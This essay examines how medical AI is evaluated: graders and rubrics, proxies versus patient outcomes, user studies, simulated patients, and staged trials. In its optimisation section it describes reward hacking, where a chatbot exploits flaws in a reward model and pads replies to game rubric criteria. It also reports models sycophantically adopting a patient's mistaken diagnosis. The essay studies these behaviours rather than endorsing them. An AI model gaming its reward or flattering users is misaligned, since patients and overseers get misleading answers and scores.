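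Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. OpenAI used GPT-4.1. When *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on a set of hard conversations. In OpenAI's results, its model o3 scored only 2.2 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, so changing the grader can affect a score more than changing the model being tested.

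OpenAI checked its grader against doctors and concluded that the two agreed about as well as doctors agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 of these checks, in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors had each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. The doctors disagreed with each other in a quarter of the cases, and all three judges agreed in only 66%. HealthBench has no source of truth beyond such opinions, so GPT-4.1 could have been right anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time. Neither extreme is likely, but agreement alone can't narrow the range.

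HealthBench, too, no longer separates models well. The InclusionMed Collaboration's eight models had HealthBench scores with a standard deviation of 4 points or less, while their averages on two harder tests of clinical reasoning ranged from 30 to 59. One of those tests, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations started by health professionals. The ten best models in *InclusionMed* had median scores on it of 69 for communicating with patients, 56 for clinical decisions and 53 for planning and carrying out treatment.

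Models can therefore still score higher on HealthBench Professional, but it's less clear what they would be getting better at. Kaul and Khurshid traced its criteria about clinical facts and decisions to their sources and found that about 86% came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. In ordinary practice, doctors follow guidelines perhaps 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap is surely bad practice, and a model that reminded doctors of the guideline would help. But doctors also depart from guidelines to suit the patient they are seeing, and they write rubrics without a patient present.

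### Tasks built on patient records

Tests built from real records keep some of the irrelevant detail that exam writers remove. MedHELM, a collection of a few dozen datasets organised around 121 clinical tasks, includes many such tests. Kaul and Khurshid count only two of its datasets that even nominally concern planning treatment. In one, a model reads the start of a doctor's note and writes a treatment plan, which is scored against a later part of the same note, often an account of an operation. This scoring treats the doctor's decision as the right answer, so a model that proposes a better plan loses points. In the other dataset, the model looks for a mistake in a note, and about a tenth of the mistakes involve treatment.

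Newer tests require the model to act. PhysicianBench has 100 cases in which a model looks up a patient's information, places orders and writes documentation inside an isolated health-record system. To complete a case, the model must pass several checkpoints. In the InclusionMed Collaboration's results, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of cases and GPT-6 Astra 46%. The ten best models failed a median of 17% of the checkpoints for carrying out an action and 13% of those for clinical reasoning, a difference that an exam could not have revealed. The test ends when the order is entered and no patient receives the treatment, so it cannot measure patient outcomes.

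Tests that use patient outcomes are very rare. Kaul and Khurshid examined a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and identified the 789 that nominally involved treatment. Of those, 89% judged the models against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks based on what happened to real patients.

### Are outcome data neglected or unavailable?

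The same gap appears in training. Kaul and Khurshid surveyed the training data of about 20 general medical models developed since 2023. The language models were trained on web pages, journal articles, exam questions and guidelines, and several were also trained on real notes or scans. None of these language models was trained on records that link a patient's treatment to what happened afterwards, though one had data on outcomes without the treatments before them. Only four models in the survey were trained on such linked records, and all four were trained purely on health records. They predict sequences of medical events and do not produce ordinary language. The largest has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while many of the language models have 70 billion or more. The survey depends on what developers chose to disclose, so it may have missed some private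 data.

Kaul and Khurshid compare this with the training of doctors, who spend years in hospitals seeing what their treatments do. A model trained only on guidelines can miss what doctors learn there. Their example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. Her heart drug, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium. She improved after her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Their explanation is plausible, though, because guidelines list what to add for each condition and rarely cover how to trace a symptom to a drug the patient already takes.

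They argue that developers have neglected outcome data more than they have lacked it. For example, CRITICAL, a free dataset available to researchers, follows about 400,000 intensive-care patients before, during and after their stay. They reply to the objection that such training would invade patients' privacy by saying that developers already train on notes and scans, which are no less sensitive. They concede that most databases aren't ready for training at scale. American law requires hospitals to store records in standard formats, but the same entry can mean different things at two hospitals that use the same format.

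The argument is persuasive but incomplete. If developers handle confounding carefully enough, a model can learn from past records what treatments do, and such a model would probably have given the 87-year-old better advice. Kaul and Khurshid also suggest testing whether models can predict the results of completed randomised trials, which would be a much better standard than a panel's opinion. But even every hospital record in the country would not show how doctors will respond to a new model's advice.

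### Three verdicts on the same care plans

Most evaluations rely on one proxy, so they can't show whether another would have given a different result. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used several in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Such workers have a three-year diploma and are often the only staff a patient sees in rural areas.

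A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. Neither version was used, because a physician at the clinic then saw the patient afresh and treated them. Afterwards, that physician reviewed both versions without being told which came first. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

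The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. For the first few weeks, a software error caused physicians to always see the original plan first, so the researchers limited the blinded ratings to the 491 later visits, about 450 of which had usable data. Three academic physicians who never met the patients separately reviewed the notes for 59 of these visits. Earlier studies of such tools in working clinics, including one of AI Consult in Kenya, had relied on reviewers reading notes after the visit.

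In response to the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them give better care. The academic reviewers also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients mostly saw no difference.

| Who judged the plans | Any error | Short-term harm | Long-term harm |
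|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers, 59 patients | 63% (−16) | 50% (−13) | 20% (−8) |
| Clinic physicians, same 59 patients | 93% (−4) | 90% (−5) | 47% (−7) |
| Clinic physicians, about 450 patients | 64% (−1) | 52% (−2) | 9% (−1) |

The table gives the share of original plans with each problem and, in brackets, the change in percentage points after the model's advice. Only the changes in the top row are clearly larger than chance would produce. With 59 patients, the clinic physicians could have missed a real improvement. With 450, the uncertainty is much smaller, and the share of plans with any error is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 4 points. They noticed slightly fewer missing medicines (38% of plans, down 2.5 points) and slightly more useless tests.

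The laboratory results were mixed. After the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative (from 52% of patients to 48%), an improvement because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria was rare. But they ordered more negative tests for urinary infection (7% to 11%) and anaemia (8% to 13%), and hardly any more of the ill patients got tested. Among patients with a known result, the revised plans included 24 more anaemia tests, one of which was positive. Of the 49 people found to have anaemia, 44 would still have gone untested. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions did not measurably change.

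The academic reviewers saw much more benefit than the clinic physicians did, and Abaluck and colleagues found that much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to address it, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this. The academic reviewers may have been right, because they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does its damage years later. Or the clinic physicians may have known from talking to patients that they had come about something else and wouldn't keep taking the tablets.

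The clinic physicians were also an imperfect standard. Their own plans would have missed 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia. They also tended to prefer whichever plan they believed the AI had influenced, although correcting for this barely changed the results. They and the academic reviewers agreed little more often than chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm. Still, a developer would have reported a clear success if it had hired only the academic reviewers, and would probably have dropped the product if it had hired only the clinic physicians.

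Part of the problem was the advice. The model made almost four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient, its suggestions about tests improved a little.

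None of these measures is a patient outcome. The physician treated everybody, which protected the patients but also meant that the model's advice could not affect their health. If the academic reviewers were right about blood pressure, the benefit would have been fewer strokes in 2035.

### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

Clinical researchers learned to distrust convincing proxies in the 1980s. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a randomised trial of two of these drugs, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but they also affected the heart in other ways.

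Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already set out what a valid surrogate requires. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the patient outcome. S has to predict Y, and in addition

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment she had should not help us predict how she will do. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. For the heart drugs, a regular heartbeat failed this test as a surrogate, because patients whose heartbeat became regular on the drug were in more danger than those whose heartbeat was regular without it.

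Ratings of care plans can also fail in a less obvious way, by rising while recovery rates stay the same. Suppose reviewers rate 1,000 care plans and call half of them good. Of the patients with good plans, 90% recover within a month, compared with 70% of those with poor plans, so 800 recover altogether. The clinic then brings in an AI tool, and reviewers now rate 900 of 1,000 plans as good. If the rating were a valid surrogate for recovery, we would expect 880 patients to recover. But suppose the tool only made 400 poor plans read better, by adding sensible advice that nobody follows. Those 400 patients still recover at a rate of 70%, so the total remains 800.

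Looking at the ratings again wouldn't reveal the problem. Patients with plans rated good would still recover more often (81% against 70%), so the correlation would still be positive. But a good rating used to mean a 90% chance of recovery and now means 81%, and a developer could notice the drop only by following patients both with the tool and without it. A correlation like Kim and Yoon's therefore could not establish that raising a model's score makes patients healthier, even if it were much higher and measured against real outcomes.

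Prentice's condition is so strict that hardly any surrogate meets it perfectly. In practice, researchers collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate this way. A developer could do the same for rubric scores, but it would need many trials in which patients' doctors used models with different scores, and those trials would already provide much of the outcome data it lacked.

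### What happens when developers optimise the proxy

A proxy that works as a measurement can stop working once a developer trains a model to score well on it. Some of this is plain statistics. Suppose a reply's score S is the sum of its real quality Q and an error e, which covers anything the grader rewards that doesn't help the patient. If Q and e are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of a reply with a given score is

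E[Q | S] = average quality + [var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(e))] × (S − average score)

If the quality of replies and the error in their scores vary equally, a reply that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points better than average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from many still improves quality, but only by about half as much as it raises the score.

Training on a flawed score can do more harm than testing with one, because training changes which replies the model produces. It makes habits that raise the score more common, even if they help no one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect outside medicine. The researchers used one large model in place of a human judge, trained other models to imitate its verdicts, and then optimised a chatbot against these imitator models. The imitators' scores kept rising, but the judge's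 score rose at first and then fell as the chatbot learned to exploit the imitators' mistakes. When the imitators were larger and had been trained on more verdicts, the chatbot could be optimised for longer before the judge's score fell.

Rubrics have a weakness of this kind because most criteria award points for mentioning something, so a longer reply has more chances to score. HealthBench Professional now adjusts its scores for length, which reduces the incentive to write more. A model could also learn to recommend a doctor's visit in every reply, or to list many possible causes of a headache. Each of these might satisfy a criterion that a doctor wrote for good reasons, but a patient who is told to see a doctor in every reply may stop taking the recommendation seriously.

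The same can happen with measurements that look objective. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of software that helps doctors spot polyps, small growths in the bowel, during a colonoscopy. Finding more polyps doesn't always help patients, because some, like some of the small tumours that screening finds, would never have caused trouble. A developer who trains the software for the highest count may mostly be adding polyps of this kind.

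The best-known case in healthcare is older and involved commercial software rather than a language model. Some American health systems used the software to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support and appointments. The developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so they trained the software to predict each person's future medical costs, which are generally higher for sick people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of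 Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Even a perfect prediction of cost would have reproduced the difference in spending. Working with the developer, Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the software to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%. They could find the problem only because they had the patients' diagnoses and test results as well as their bills.

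## What is lost when people use the model

Even a developer with a good proxy usually scores the model working alone. In practice, someone has to describe the problem, read the reply and decide what to do. The warfarin tool takes its information directly from the patient's record, but a chatbot depends on what the patient types.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when people use the model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that begin at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, which could be self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the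 conditions that could explain each scenario.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two scenarios. Three randomly assigned groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind, which counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

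| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Compared with the people who used a chatbot, the control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The fall from 95% to 34% in identifying conditions is the study's best-known result, but the results on level of care probably matter more for health. Someone who reaches hospital in time can still get the right treatment even if they are mistaken about their condition. The models alone were wrong about the level of care 44% of the time, and people using them did about 12 points worse, so most of the failure was not due to users.

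Testing the models alone would have been a poor way to choose between them. When tested alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99% of its attempts and Command R+ in 91%. In conversations with participants, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than Llama 3 (73% against 67%), although chance could explain that difference. Exam questions were no better a guide. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

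None of the participants was seeking help for the illness they were asked about. They were paid £2.25 to read a description beginning with words like "You have a persistent headache" and act as that patient. The experiment measured decisions about imaginary illnesses, so nobody's health could get better or worse as a result. Real patients might do better than the participants, because they can feel their symptoms and have more reason to take care, or worse, because they don't start with a clear description written by doctors. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a description that a clinician could use. The doctors' descriptions closed much of that gap for Bean's participants.

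### Dividing up the 61 points

Anyone who treats a benchmark score as a forecast is making assumptions about how people will use the model, and Raman and colleagues sort these into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the questions and conversations the model will meet, for example that a doctor writes the question and the model answers once. A developer can test them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the output and what follows from it, so testing them takes data on behaviour or health. Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum,

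R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_k

where R_B is the performance of model f on the benchmark, R_D is its performance in use, and each Γ is the change that comes from dropping one assumption. They then apply this to Bean's results for naming a condition:

| What is being scored | Correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| Its answer to a single message from a participant | 83% | 12 |
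| Its answer after a conversation of several turns | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's own answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two losses come from task assumptions and total 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the other 30 to outcome assumptions and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap.

The even split depends on the order of the steps. In the last step, participants kept 34 of every 64 correct answers, or 53%. If they kept the same share regardless of the model's accuracy, and that loss were counted first, the 95% would fall by 45 points to about 50%, leaving only 16 points for the task assumptions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that order matters and offer their figures as a rough ranking. They add that the total for task assumptions is the same in any order, but this is true only if both task assumptions come before the users' decisions.

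If a developer fixed everything that goes wrong in the conversation but users still kept only 53% of the model's correct answers, about 50% of users would get the right answer. A developer could easily misread this table and expect 65%, by assuming that all 31 points lost in the conversation would be recovered.

The last 30 points are also what the earlier steps left unexplained. A shorter account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), attributes all 30 to "decision mediation", meaning that the patient, not the model, makes the final choice. Some of the 30 may instead come from the scoring. A single match counted as correct, and the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation while participants listed 1.33, so the models' longer lists had a better chance of being correct.

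Bean and colleagues themselves found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, or 69% on average. Using 69% instead of 64% changes the split slightly, so that the task assumptions account for 26 points and the remainder is about 34. All these figures come from one experiment with ten scenarios and three models, so the exact shares mean little. But it seems safe to say that both losses were large, and that a developer who looked only at conversations would have missed one of them.

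### How people lose a correct answer

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out relevant information, and only 7 of those participants added more later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In another scenario, two people reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other. Only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about. Bean and colleagues attribute the conflicting advice to inconsistency in the model, which may be right, but the missing detail could also explain it.

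Users can also push a model towards the wrong answer. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found leading questions like this in 11,000 real conversations about health, along with many messages that lacked context. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested what happens when a patient insists on a mistaken belief. Models playing the doctor changed their diagnosis to match the belief, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The patients in that study were also language models, and real patients may express their beliefs differently.

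Sometimes the model gives the right answer and the user can't pick it out. In Bean's study, only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those participants finally listed, so participants chose hardly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Advice about what to do can be just as hard to sort through. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a reply to a dizzy user that contains sensible medical information throughout. The user first needs to answer a question, but the reply doesn't ask it until the very end.

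It is harder to tell whether people are wrong to ignore advice, because bad advice should be ignored. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Thirty said they had followed the advice, but nobody knows how many of the other 33 should have followed it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions with known answers. After answering each question, they saw an AI tool's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer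 65% of the time. The published counts imply that the tool alone was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

Doctors were more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice when they thought a source supported it. When the tool's answer was correct, they adopted it in 77% of cases if they saw support for it in a source, compared with 34% if they saw none. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing wrong answers may have been harder. Still, a developer who adds citations to make a tool safer should check whether they also make doctors more likely to accept its wrong answers.

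*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other trials with doctors that had similar results. In one, a randomised trial, doctors handled patient-care tasks better with GPT-4 than without it, but they took longer and did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone. The other, a 2026 trial of diagnosis, found much the same.

These doctors gained from the AI, while the members of the public in Bean's experiment did not. Medical knowledge may explain the difference, since someone who knows what the suggested conditions are can judge which one fits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an even larger gain among 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model chose correctly and none of the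 others did. So the losses that Bean and colleagues measured depend on who uses the model and how much the case description already contains.

### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were well behind the best models when the results came out in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would do better. Most tests of newer models can't show whether they would, because the tests either don't involve users or don't score what users decide.

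Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested models without human participants. They gave 45 cases based on real patients to ten ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, and asked what level of care each patient needed. They write that the effect on users' decisions still needs testing. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) also had no human participants. Newer models still have some of the old problems, even when tested without users. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that when GPT-5 was given the same case several times, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models on follow-up questions that real patients had asked doctors online. GPT-5 did best, but only 41.2% of its answers were fully correct. Across the five models, the rate of wrong answers roughly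 tripled between the first question and the third.

Google has run much larger studies with real users. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app, built on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average, judged by whether the model's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a clinician. This is good evidence that a model can recover much of what users leave out by asking them questions. But the accuracy result covers only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, and the researchers scored the model's list, not what people did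 after reading it.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a study that Google offered to 5,960 American adults. People who prepared for a doctor's appointment with a specially designed chatbot felt readier and more confident about what to ask than people who used an ordinary one. Clinicians also rated the specially designed chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive. These findings are useful for judging a product, but the health workers in Kano also felt that the model had helped them, and their patients' laboratory tests showed little sign that it had.

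### Could simulated patients take their place?

Recruiting people for every new version of a model is slow, so developers would like to use a second model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o as the participant. It read each scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions, 300 times in all. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

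The simulator gave little indication of which cases give people trouble, which could have made it useful even if it was always too optimistic. For each 10-point increase in simulated participants' scores on level of care, real participants' scores rose by only about 2 to 3 points. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. The simulated participants were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

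The trouble may be that a language model playing a patient is easier to help than a real patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on tasks outside medicine. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike, and they showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real users, which made the assistants being tested look better than they were.

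Developers can make simulated patients more difficult. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise of the kinds found in real patients' communication, which lowered the diagnostic accuracy of large models by 15 to 17 points and of small ones by 22 to 25. But the size of the drop depends partly on how much noise the designers choose to add. Basing simulated patients on real conversations is a better approach. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) studied 2,053 conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that controls the patient's medical details, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites similar work outside medicine, where simulators trained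 on real conversations exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had missed. It also cites evidence that simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects better than others, so a test could miss problems that affect only some patients.

Simulators like these could become a cheap way to test task assumptions, because developers can check the simulated conversations against real ones. Checking whether simulated patients also make realistic decisions is much harder. If a real transcript ends with the chatbot telling someone to go to hospital, the developer would still have to find out whether that person went.

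## Evaluation in stages, from stored data to live care

To learn whether people act on a model's advice, a developer eventually has to let real people use it. Staged evaluation leads up to this with a series of tests, each closer to real care than the last. Whether and how the evaluation continues depends on the result of each test. Drug companies similarly give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients.

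For the warfarin flag, the full series would be a test on the developer's own stored records, a test on another organisation's records, a silent trial, a small supervised live study, a comparative trial, and then monitoring for as long as doctors use the tool. Few tools complete the series. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

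### Stored records, at home and elsewhere

In a retrospective test, the developer runs the model on stored records that it did not use for training, to find out whether the model has learned a general pattern or only memorised its training examples. The developer measures how well the model separates, for example, patients who had a bleed from those who didn't. It also checks calibration, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have bled. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, recommend keeping all of a patient's records in either the training set or the test set, and testing on a later period than the training data. Yang and colleagues add that the information the model needs to score well must also be available when the prediction is most needed. If the model performs better than whatever clinicians use now, the developer has a reason to continue, but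 only for patients like those in its data.

External validation runs the same model on another organisation's records. Even if the model recognises illness equally well there, its alerts can be far less reliable if illness is rarer. Fazilati and colleagues give the example of a test that flags 80% of ill people and 12.5% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people of whom 200 are ill, it flags 160 ill people and 100 healthy ones, so 62% of its positive results are right. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 people are ill, it would flag 16 ill people and about 122 healthy ones, so only 12% of its positive results would be right.

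Epic's sepsis model is the standard warning against skipping this stage. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it despite thin independent evidence of its accuracy. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 admissions at their own hospital. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis. Part of the drop in AUROC came from a harder test, which defined sepsis differently and excluded alerts that arrived after a clinician had already intervened. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from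 0.47 to 0.83 for this version, and TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a meta-analysis.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, but the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely, from a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or send far more alerts than its nurses can handle. With each system at its own 60% threshold, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis patients,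 depending on the system, because they met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

A model can also perform well at new sites, but its developer can't tell beforehand whether it will. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals in the emergency departments of a community health system and found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96.

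Good external results do not show whether alerts help patients, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure this. They also tested the new version after the hospitals had switched it on. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Because staff could see the new alerts, an alert might have prompted the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers later used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal would have been to run both versions with their alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

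### Running the model where nobody can see it

A silent trial runs the model on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians. It tests whether the model works with current patients' data and the hospital's computer systems before anyone can act on its mistakes.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model estimates from an ultrasound image whether the child will need surgery. This estimate could spare many infants years of scans and some painful tests. On held-out images from the original data, the model's AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital while the clinicians treated them as usual. Its AUROC on these patients was 0.50, and at the chosen setting it marked every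 kidney as obstructed.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining the model on both sets, they ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients, because good results on the data that had guided the repair would have proved little. The AUROC was 0.91, and the model now identified 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly ruled out obstruction in 54% of the others.

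No doctor or parent saw any of the wrong predictions. For the same reason, a silent trial cannot test a tool's effect on care. The value of deploying a model was E[Y(D(X, f(X)))], the average outcome when doctors decide after seeing its output. In a silent trial they decide without it, so the patients' average outcome is

E[Y(D(X))]

and f does not appear. If the Toronto team had swapped its model for one that gave random answers, the same infants would have had the same operations and recovered just as well.

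The trial does show how patients fare without the tool, which is the other half of the comparison. It can also show how much room there is for improvement. Suppose the warfarin flag runs silently for three months and marks 200 prescriptions, and the doctor or a pharmacist spots the problem unaided in 120 of them. The flag could have helped only the other 80 patients. If switching painkillers prevents 10 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, switching all 80 would prevent 0.8 of a bleed on average, so a clinic might reasonably stop there even if the tool is very accurate.

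Kwong and colleagues suggest settling other questions before patients' care depends on a model, such as whether it works equally well for each sex and each make of scanner, how long it takes to use, and what families think of it. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist, and that some trials tracked measures of no clinical use. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. McCradden, who now leads Project CANAIRI, which is drafting guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

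Many models never reach a prospective test. PACS-AI is open-source software that lets a hospital run imaging models inside its own systems, first with the results hidden from clinicians and then with the results visible. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at six Canadian sites. The team gives every model a readiness level, from R1 (it runs on the platform) through R2 and R3 (it has passed internal, then external validation) to R4 (it has been run prospectively on clinicians' patients). The registry lists ten families of models, but only two models, both in the same family, have completed prospective deployment. An audit found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan. The same model could also give different results with different versions of a common software library, so the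 team now ships ten test scans with each model to check that a new site reproduces the expected output. Kadoury and colleagues conclude that models were held back mostly because hospitals lacked the means to run, monitor and correct them, and rarely because of their accuracy.

### Small live studies

In the next stage, a few clinicians see the model's output and someone checks what they do with it. Ten doctors might use the warfarin flag for a month while a pharmacist reviews every flagged order the same day. The developer can now observe D, the decision doctors make after seeing the flag, and learn whether the flag arrives in time and what goes wrong. The evaluation would move on to the following stage if doctors followed enough of the good flags and nobody was seriously harmed.

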